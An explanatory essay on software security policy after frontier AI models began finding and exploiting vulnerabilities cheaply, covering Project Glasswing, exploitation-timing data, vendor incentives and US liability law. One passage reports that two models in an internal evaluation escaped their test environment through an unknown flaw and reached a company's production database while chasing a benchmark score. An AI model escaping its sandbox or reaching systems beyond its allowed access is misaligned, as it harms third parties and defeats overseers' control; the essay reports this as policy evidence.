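# Software security policy in the age of frontier AI: why governments have been slow to act

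## Software flaws, who fixes them, and what AI has changed

Software security policy consists of the laws, purchasing rules and public programmes with which governments try to make software safer and limit the damage when it fails. It deals with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to break a program's security, for example to read data they have no right to or to take over the machine. Large programs always contain flaws, and some of them are vulnerabilities. The vendor is the company that makes a program and sells or licenses it. The operator is the organisation that runs it, such as a hospital, a bank or a government agency. Operators and the people whose data they hold suffer most of the harm from vendors' mistakes.

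For decades this arrangement was tolerable because finding a serious vulnerability took scarce and expensive skill. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that the best protection most code had was that it wasn't worth an expert's time. In April 2026 it became clear that AI models were removing that protection.

### From coding error to installed patch

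FFmpeg is a free library of code for handling video, and nearly every major service that shows video relies on it. In 2003 its programmers added support for H.264, a common video format, and introduced a small error: a value that stood for "empty" could also occur as a real number. The error was harmless until 2010, when a rewrite of the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability that let a specially built video crash the program. Sixteen years later, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed its history.

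Nobody knew about that flaw when the software shipped, but commercial vendors often ship flaws knowingly. They test a product before release, record the flaws they find and fix only some of them, and the buyer never sees the list. Sistany argues that vendors make the cheap repairs first, so the remaining flaws tend to be deep in the product's design, and these are often the most useful to an attacker.

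The flaw was discovered late, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day. Whoever finds one decides what to do with it. A criminal or a spy agency may write an exploit (a working method, usually code, for using the vulnerability) and keep it secret. Anthropic, the AI company that built the model, found this flaw. It spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code, which also turned up other flaws.

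Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Anthropic's policy sets that deadline at 90 days plus 45. A flaw that becomes public normally receives an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a system that the US government funds. If attackers use the flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

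To remediate a vulnerability, or remove it, the vendor (in FFmpeg's case, the maintainers) must first write a patch. The vendor pays for this work and decides when to do it. Writing the new code may be the smaller part. Sistany also lists working out what else the change affects, adapting it for older versions still in use, scheduling a release, and waiting for customers to upgrade. Each operator must then install the patch, at its own expense and at a time of its choosing. When a company has built FFmpeg into its own product, its customers usually cannot update the library themselves and must wait for the company to do it. Delay after a patch is published is dangerous because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

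Outsiders mostly can't see how long each step takes. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Only 15.7% had a dated patch, and none had a public date for when the vendor first heard of the problem, so nobody can calculate from these records how long a vendor took to act on a report.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

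The FFmpeg flaw was a minor part of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest one the company described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, along with a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, test its guesses and revise them. A second copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

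The largest change was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found many flaws in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model to do this; the skill came with general improvement in coding and reasoning.

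Outsiders could check little of it at first, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch and Anthropic withheld the details. The best evidence of quality came from hired specialists, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's count of 23,019 findings with the 126 that had become published CVE entries. Slow repair could explain the gap, as could a large number of unimportant findings, and the public record does not show which.

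Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. They included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to repair the most important systems before other models became as capable. This meant that a private company decided who would first learn of the flaws the model found.

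The arrangement has since loosened, and Anthropic now relies less on restricting who may use the model than on restricting what the public version will do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes a public product and a restricted one built on the same model. The next pair followed the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their documentation, explains that Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers that block dangerous uses. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a three-tier programme in which security professionals who qualify get fewer of these blocks.

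### What independent tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. Some tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview has a 73% success rate on them. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

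AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished that network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, so a second company had reached a similar level within weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards such skills as a by-product of general progress in AI, so they are unlikely to stay with one developer.

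These networks were easy targets in important ways. The model started with access to them, there were no defenders or defensive software, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but that these results don't show how it would fare against a well-defended one.

An accident in July 2026 provided evidence from a real company's system, outside the laboratory. Sistany recounts that during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, two models running without their usual safety filters escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack anything; they were trying to score well on a benchmark. A single incident can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

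Anthropic's later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have stronger overall cyber capabilities than any model the company had released before, according to their system card, the technical report that accompanied them. They match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber evaluations.

### How fast attackers move

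One statistic turns up constantly in arguments for urgent action. The median time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, gives it for 3,549 pairs, each matching a CVE entry with an exploit, from a snapshot of July 2026. The original is a website, Zero Day Clock, which recalculates its figures as new data arrive. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* contains this series, from a slightly earlier count of 3,515:

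| Year of CVE identifier | Exploited vulnerabilities | Median days to exploitation | Exploited on or before the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% |

The sample contains only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of all published ones. It provides some evidence of how quickly attackers used those vulnerabilities, but not of how likely they are to use any given flaw.

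Zero Day Clock's trend is also partly an artefact. The project groups flaws by the year in their identifier, and a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be exploited. A flaw disclosed on 1 January 2025 was only 546 days old at the July snapshot, so an interval of 771 days was impossible for that year. Late cases will raise the recent medians. The early medians, meanwhile, are probably too high. The KEV catalogue opened in November 2021 with 287 entries, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that such listing dates show when entries were added, often years after the attacks began. Zero Day Clock tries to correct for this by using the dates of published exploit code for older flaws, but those dates don't show when attacks began either.

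Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also objects that the date of a CVE entry often differs from the date the flaw became public. Jericho works on a competing commercial database, which lists 89 vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure in 2024, compared with the clock's 320. A figure of zero days also needs careful interpretation, because Zero Day Clock counts every exploitation before disclosure as zero days and many of its dates are accurate only to the day.

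VulnCheck supplies some of the clock's data, yet Garrity's median is 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026. The clock's figures and Garrity's can both be right, because Garrity starts from the flaws whose exploitation came to light in a given period, however old they were, and old flaws raise the median.

The data support a more modest finding, that more flaws are now exploited by the day of disclosure. Multiplying out the table gives about 52 such flaws in 2018, roughly 300 in 2024 and 260 in 2025. Missing late cases cannot explain that rise, though better record-keeping explains some of it. For these flaws, a patch released with the public announcement comes too late. AI did not cause most of the change. As Mayoral-Vilches concedes, most of the fall in the time from disclosure to exploitation came by the end of 2023, when AI agents could not yet do this work.

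### Older and open models find some of the same flaws

Soon after the Glasswing announcement, AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave the relevant pieces of code to eight other models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the test, notes that only one of the eight fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw, and that the testers had narrowed the search beforehand.

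That is a serious limitation, since knowing where to look is most of the work. To address it, AISLE built a simple scanning program that directs small models through an entire codebase. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, this setup finds the FreeBSD flaw without any hint of its location, along with new bugs that the FreeBSD maintainers confirmed. A researcher with no stake in AISLE's product reached a similar result. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how ordinary commercial models reproduced the findings of frontier models when used in a well-designed workflow.

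The small models still fall short of Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw is much easier than building an exploit for it, and the large jump in Anthropic's own figures was in exploits. Withholding one model therefore delays exploitation more than discovery, and delays neither for long. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can never withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag holds, restricting a model gives defenders about that much time, which helps them only if somebody repairs the flaws in the meantime.

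### Which duties existed in April 2026

When Anthropic made its announcement, the broadest law on the subject, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, had been in force since December 2024 but did not yet oblige vendors to prevent, disclose or repair vulnerabilities. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to a risk assessment, and repair those found later without delay. Another EU law, NIS2, already required operators of essential services to have a procedure for handling vulnerabilities, though not to fix any particular one. The United Kingdom required manufacturers of consumer connected devices to publish a contact for vulnerability reports and say how long they would provide security updates.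 The United States had no general federal statute requiring vendors to repair the software they sold.

Some rules do apply to software vendors, but according to Sistany, none takes effect just because a vendor knows about a flaw. A company can find a serious flaw in its own product, rate it, postpone the repair and ship, and under the European Act it doesn't have to report the flaw until someone else finds and exploits it. This used to be rare, but it becomes common when flaws are easy to find.

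Commentators disagree about whether this is a failure of policy. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company sells AI defences for robots, argues that even the European Act will certify products against conditions that no longer exist. A vendor can also escape a duty that covers only known flaws by not looking for them. Garrity thinks the danger is overhyped on present evidence, because attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI helped to find, about the same proportion as for vulnerabilities in general. The danger depends largely on whether attacks will increase as more flaws are found. Garrity's data end in June 2026, which may be too early to show an increase, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

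## Why vendors underinvest in security

The usual economic explanation for insecure software is that vendors decide how much to spend on security, but other people bear most of the losses when vendors spend too little. Even careful and competent vendors can underinvest for this reason. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the classic statement of this view, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology.

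### Who bears the loss

Anderson's first example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

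Software customers bear the cost of installing patches and most of the harm from attacks, according to *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025). The paper identifies both an externality, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, and moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Licence terms usually limit what the vendor owes customers to the price of the product, yet the paper argues that the vendor could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

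Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. Similarly, a hospital has some reason to protect its patients' records, but less than the patients do.

### What buyers cannot see

Customers usually can't judge how secure a product is, a problem economists call information asymmetry. If they could, they would pay less for a weak product, and the vendor would lose money even if no court held it responsible. The standard account of the effects of information asymmetry is George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, which Anderson applied to security products.

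A software vendor that spends heavily on security can't prove that its product is more secure, so a cheaper rival can undercut it. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore, who concluded that developers get no reward for strengthening their code. Owners of good cars face the same problem when only sellers know which cars are good. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though people would pay $3,000 for one.

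Security certificates have incentive problems of their own. Under the old Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later international scheme, Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can look for a lenient one. Anderson and Moore found some schemes so badly run that approved products were less secure than randomly chosen ones. Sistany points out that a Common Criteria evaluator may certify a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the expected attacker has. AI reduces the time and expertise an attack requires, but evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier.

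AI widens the gap between what vendors and buyers know, because a vendor that scans its code with a capable model finds many more flaws. Buyers can run AI tools too, but they seldom have the source code. Sistany suggests that buyers ask each vendor what fraction of known flaws it fixed before release and how it searched for them, since a vendor could improve the fraction by searching less. Vendors do not publish this figure.

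### The reward for shipping early

Security work takes time as well as money, and in software the time can matter more. Anderson attributes this to three features of software markets: a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around a product find it costly to leave. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor that arrives late with a secure product may find no customers left. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational.

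A new platform must also attract outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 shipped with so little protection. By the time customers begin to care about security, many can't easily switch to another platform.

### A model of the vendor's decision

A small model shows how these incentives combine. A vendor chooses its security spending x. The probability of a serious attack is p(x) = p₀·e^(−kx), where p₀ is the probability if the vendor spends nothing and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. An attack causes a total loss H. The vendor bears a share s of that loss, through lost sales, compensation and repair costs. It chooses x to minimise its own total cost:

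x + s·p(x)·H

The first dollar of spending saves the vendor s·k·p₀·H dollars in expected losses. If that product is 1 or less, the vendor spends nothing. If it is more than 1, the vendor does best by spending x = ln(s·k·p₀·H)/k. Society bears the entire loss, so the same formula with s = 1 gives the best level of spending for society.

The figures below are invented for illustration: H = $100m, p₀ = 0.2 and k = 0.5 per $1m.

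| Case | Vendor's share of loss | Security spending | Chance of attack | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 100% | $4.6m | 2% | $2m |
| Low share | 5% | $0 | 20% | $20m |
| Higher share | 20% | $1.4m | 10% | $10m |
| Low share, AI doubles p₀ | 5% | $0 | 40% | $40m |
| Low share, AI doubles p₀ and k | 5% | $0.7m | 20% | $20m |

At the social optimum, a 2% chance of attack remains, because removing it would cost more than it would save. The presence of some flaws in shipped software therefore does not prove that vendors underinvest in security.

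A vendor that bears 5% of the loss spends nothing on security, because its first dollar would save society $10 but save the vendor only 50 cents. A vendor that bears 20% spends enough to halve the chance of attack, but that is still less than a third of the best amount for society.

If AI makes attacks easier and doubles p₀, the expected loss to everyone rises from $20m to $40m, but the 5% vendor's own part rises only from $1m to $2m. The socially optimal level of security spending rises to about $6m, but the vendor still spends nothing, because its first dollar of spending would save it exactly one dollar. Any further increase in the threat would make it start spending.

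In the last case, AI also makes defence cheaper, so each dollar reduces risk twice as quickly. The vendor that bears 5% of the loss now spends $0.7m without any change in the law. That brings the chance of attack back to its pre-AI level of 20%, while the optimum of about $3.7m would reduce it to 1%. Once a vendor spends anything, the remaining expected loss is 1/(s·k), whatever the value of p₀. Doubling either the vendor's share or the effectiveness of its spending therefore halves that loss.

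It is uncertain whether AI will double k. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for over 80% of the flaws in standard tests, but somebody had already located and described those flaws, so they were the easiest to repair. Vendors also have difficulty finding flaws before attackers do. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, in which an attacker finds one and the defender finds 100,000. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. But if AI lets vendors find nearly all the serious flaws in a program, k could rise a great deal.

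The model leaves out the cost of a late release, which would reduce the vendor's spending further. It also omits what operators do to protect themselves. If vendors paid for every loss, operators would have less reason to install patches or keep backups, so the vendor's ideal share of losses is probably below 100%.

### Evidence from share prices and customers

Nobody has measured s directly, but share prices provide indirect evidence. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) linked vulnerabilities discovered between 2006 and 2023 to the vendors responsible and to those vendors' corporate customers. In the three days around an announcement, the vendor's shares fell by 0.22% to 0.27%, adjusted for the wider market. Customers' shares didn't react at first but fell by 0.6% to 0.8% over the following quarter. When attackers used a vulnerability against a customer,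 that customer's shares fell by 1.08% to 1.28% within three days.

Customers' investment and sales growth fell too. Ottonello and Rizzo also found that exposure to a vulnerability was followed by more attacks that used software flaws, but not by more attacks of other kinds, and that minor vulnerabilities had no such effect. These findings make it less likely that the declines occurred only because badly run companies buy bad software.

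These percentages don't show how the combined loss is split between a vendor and its customers, because that also depends on how much each company is worth. Suppose a vendor had ten customers, each worth as much as itself. If its shares fell by 0.25% and theirs by 0.7%, it would bear about 3% of the combined loss. A company such as Microsoft is worth more than most of its customers and would bear a larger share. The comparison also covers only listed companies, so it misses losses to hospitals, schools and individuals.

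On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers. This was an accident, not an attack, but better testing prevents this kind of failure. The new feature was built to take 21 pieces of data but received 20. Several rounds of tests missed the mismatch, and CrowdStrike released the update to everyone instead of trying it on a few machines first. Insurers estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion.

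CrowdStrike's shares fell 44% in two weeks. According to Biczók and colleagues, they almost recovered over the next two months, partly because large customers find it hard to replace such a product. The company published a detailed analysis and promised to release updates in stages, so the episode seems to have changed its practices. Still, a fall that lasts about two months gives a vendor much less reason to test its products than a lasting one would.

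Criminals exploited MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, on a huge scale in 2023, but the financial penalty for the company has so far been slight. Progress Software (2026) described its 2025 financial year as its "strongest year ever" and reported net retention of 100%, meaning that revenue from existing customers held steady overall. It reported net costs of about $15m for responding to cyber incidents over the financial years 2023 to 2025, or 0.6% of revenue. The company spent 19% to 20% of revenue on product development both before and after the attack, so there is no sign of a large increase in engineering effort, although it may have moved staff to security within that budget. The retention figure covers all its products, an acquisition added to its growth, and lawsuits could still add to the cost.

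### Whether reputation and contracts are enough

The software industry says the market already disciplines vendors. In The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, industry representatives argue that businesses invest in security to keep their customers and reputations, and that customers who dislike a contract can negotiate a better one. Henry Young, of the trade group BSA, adds that worrying about liability takes time away from more valuable work.

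In the model, reputation is part of s. The fall in vendors' share prices confirms the industry's point that s is above zero, but the CrowdStrike and Progress cases suggest that it often isn't large enough. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told The Record that some VPN companies, which sell software for secure remote access, were obvious proof that the market doesn't punish negligence. A group of technical experts advising CISA also concluded that warnings about lost business don't give vendors enough reason to fix security bugs.

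Contracts help some customers more than others. A large bank may be able to insist on security terms, and since vendors generally sell the same code to everyone, its demands can also protect smaller buyers. But few companies have leverage over a large software vendor, and few know enough about security to ask for the right terms. The people whose data these customers hold have no contract with the vendor.

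Investors could also apply pressure if they had the right information. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, 2026) measured cyber risk using the earnings calls of over 14,000 listed companies. They found that it affects share returns and profits and that options prices reflect it, and they put its worldwide cost at roughly $1 trillion a year. *Do Financial Markets Understand Cybersecurity* instead counts the network ports (numbered entry points to a company's computers) that anyone can reach from the internet. Companies with many exposed ports later suffered more breaches, and their shares underperformed others by 0.33% a month. If investors had understood the risk, share prices would have reflected it from the start. Investors seem to respond to what managers discuss and to miss weaknesses that an outsider could find with a simple scan. Both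 studies measure the risk to the exposed company, which is usually the operator, so even well-informed investors would put pressure on operators before vendors.

### Stolen passwords and phishing

Opponents of new duties for vendors also argue that insecure software isn't the main problem, because attackers more often trick people or steal their passwords. The largest recent body of evidence is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Among breaches that didn't begin with an employee's mistake or misuse of access, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, in which a deceptive message persuades somebody to act, accounted for 16%, and stolen or guessed credentials such as passwords for 13%. Pretexting, in which the attacker persuades the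 victim with an invented story, often by telephone, accounted for another 6%.

Exploited vulnerabilities are thus the most common single way in, for the first time in the report's 19-year history according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). But phishing, pretexting and stolen credentials together come to about 35%, slightly more than vulnerabilities. Credentials also matter after the attacker has got in, and attackers abused them at some stage in 39% of breaches. The balance varies by industry, as the breakdown in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) shows:

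| Sector | Exploited vulnerability | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% compared with the previous year, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not begun to count pretexting separately. Verizon also gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often exploit one flaw against hundreds of organisations, so the new data may have raised the share for vulnerabilities. AI's recent progress in finding flaws cannot explain the rise, because the data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

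Sophos (2026), a security company that helps victims respond to attacks, found the opposite order in its own cases, where stolen credentials, phishing and password guessing dominated. The two companies see different victims, and neither has a random sample of all attacks. Their figures support the view that vulnerabilities and stolen identities are both major causes, but don't show which is larger.

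Vendors are also not responsible for every breach that begins with a vulnerability. Many attackers use old flaws that operators could have fixed by installing an existing patch, although the vendor still sold the product with the flaw in it. Verizon found that four-fifths of the most persistently exploited flaws in the KEV catalogue had received their CVE identifiers before 2024.

Vendors spend too little on security if another dollar of their spending would prevent more than a dollar of harm, including harm to other people. That could be true even if phishing caused most breaches. Vendors also influence how often phishing succeeds. Sophos blames part of the problem on the lack of login methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys. Vendors can build these methods into their products and turn them on by default, but their incentive to do so is as weak as their incentive to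 remove flaws from their code, because most of the benefit goes to their customers.

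## How contracts and courts shield vendors from paying

Successful lawsuits would make vendors bear more of the losses their software causes. Biczók and colleagues think US law currently can't do this, and an invented case shows why. A hospital pays $200,000 a year for a program that moves files between departments. A gang exploits a vulnerability in it, locks the hospital's computers and demands a ransom. The hospital shuts down for two weeks and loses $20m in revenue and repair costs. The staff have to postpone one patient's operation, and the patient suffers a permanent injury.

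### What the licence rules out

The hospital's lawyers would start with the contract. A typical software licence disclaims any promise that the program is free of flaws. It also excludes liability for consequential losses, those that follow from a failure, such as lost revenue. It usually caps liability for any other losses at the price paid. If that price is one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $200,000, or 1% of its loss.

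Dempsey (2023) points out in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* that software licences disclaim liability to operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, just as they do to consumers. According to Biczók and colleagues, a vendor's insurance usually covers only the limited liability that its contracts leave.

US courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, on the theory that the customer accepted the risk in return for a lower price. That reasoning only fits customers that could have bargained, and few can. Many states make exceptions for fraud and gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). The hospital therefore has good reason to sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts.

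### Four obstacles in tort law

The economic loss rule stops most of these claims. TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* explains that the rule generally prevents tort claims for purely financial losses arising from a contract. If the program had started a fire, the hospital could sue in tort for the burnt building, but lost revenue is a financial loss, which courts leave to the contract. Otherwise a customer could agree to a liability cap and then escape it by calling the same complaint negligence. The rule doesn't apply when a vendor breaks a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to tamper with other people's property.

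The hospital could try product liability instead. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. But US courts have mostly treated software as a service, because the legal definition of a product refers to tangible goods. Biczók and colleagues describe recent exceptions, where courts treated the Lyft ride-hailing app and the parental controls in social media apps as products. These rulings help injured people more than they help the hospital, because the economic loss rule usually applies to strict liability too.

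To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that the vendor fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that the law requires. The flaw alone doesn't prove this. No general federal statute sets a standard of care for software, and it is hard for a court to set one because the same code may handle lunch menus in one organisation and blood-test results in another. Government and industry bodies have published secure coding standards, but vendors are mostly free to ignore them.

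AI could make negligence easier to prove. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A vendor could once argue that finding an obscure flaw would have taken an expert months. That argument is much weaker if a model could have found the flaw for a few thousand dollars. A hospital suing the vendor would still need to show that a reasonable search before release would have found that flaw.

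Finally, the hospital must prove that the vendor's carelessness caused its loss, even though a criminal did the damage. The vendor will argue that someone else's deliberate crime relieves it of responsibility. Courts often reject this argument when the crime is exactly the danger that made the conduct careless, as when a locksmith fits a bad lock and a burglar walks in. But the hospital must also show that the gang got in through this flaw rather than, for example, a stolen password. The vendor will point to any patch the hospital failed to install. The best evidence of what the vendor knew is in its files, which the hospital usually can't demand until its claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

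### Strauss v. Belle Realty

The injured patient avoids some of these obstacles, because a bodily injury is not a purely financial loss and the patient never agreed to the licence. The lack of a contract with the vendor doesn't by itself defeat a claim either. In 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court held a carmaker liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. Dempsey compares today's software vendors to carmakers before that decision.

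The same court later rejected a claim much like the patient's. In July 1977, most of New York City lost power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day, he was on his way to the basement to get water when he fell on the dark, defective stairs and was hurt. Strauss had a contract with the electricity company, Con Edison, for his own apartment, but his landlord held the contract for the stairs. A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent, and the trial court did not let the company dispute that finding.

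Strauss still lost by five votes to two. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (Kaye, 1985), the majority accepted that the fall may have been foreseeable and that a company can owe a duty to people with whom it has no contract, but held that courts must keep liability "to a controllable degree" and protect defendants from crushing exposure. Because the blackout had affected millions of people, the majority limited Con Edison's duty to those with a contract for the place where the injury happened. It relied on older cases, including one in which factory workers could not recover a day's pay they lost when an explosion cut off the power. A dissenting judge in the lower court had thought this limit unnecessary because the tenants of a building are a limited and known group.

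Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, explains why the same reasoning might protect software vendors. All customers run the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. The harm is mostly financial and spreads to people the vendor has never dealt with. Many software markets also depend on a few companies. Four vendors have more than half the market for endpoint protection (security software for individual computers), and CrowdStrike has about 20%. The estimated losses from its 2024 outage exceeded its revenue for the year, and paying for all of them might have bankrupted it and left its customers less protected.

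This reasoning perversely gives a vendor a better defence the more people its mistakes harm. Legislators could address the fear of ruinous judgments in other ways, such as by capping damages. *Strauss* is also only a New York precedent, and it concerned a utility. Courts have long made special rules for utilities. A court elsewhere could decide that a vendor of hospital software owes a duty to patients.

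### The CrowdStrike lawsuits

The lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 have tested several of these rules, and the company has won most of them.

| Who sued | Main complaint | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | Lost in June 2025 and on appeal in May 2026; one passenger has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
| Shareholders | Misleading statements | Lost in January 2026 and did not appeal |
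| Shareholders suing directors and officers on the company's behalf | Breach of duty | Courts dismissed the remaining suits in March and April 2026 |
| Delta Air Lines | Gross negligence, trespass, breach of contract and other claims | Survived in part in May 2025; the two sides were still gathering evidence in mid-2026 |

The passengers blamed CrowdStrike's poor testing for their delayed and cancelled flights. One wanted repayment for new flights and Uber rides, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025). Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that limits state regulation of airlines, blocked their claims. The court therefore never decided whether CrowdStrike owed them anything.

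The appeals court gave no reasons in its unpublished opinion in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026), which consists of the word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule. The passenger's request to the Supreme Court concerns a disagreement among appeals courts about the scope of the airline law (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). Even if the passenger wins, the decision may do little to clarify a software vendor's duties to strangers.

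Delta's case is more relevant to the hospital. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and is seeking roughly $500m. CrowdStrike relied on the liability cap in its contract and on Georgia's economic loss rule, according to NBC Philadelphia. Delta replied that CrowdStrike had also broken duties independent of the contract, for example by changing Delta's computers without permission.

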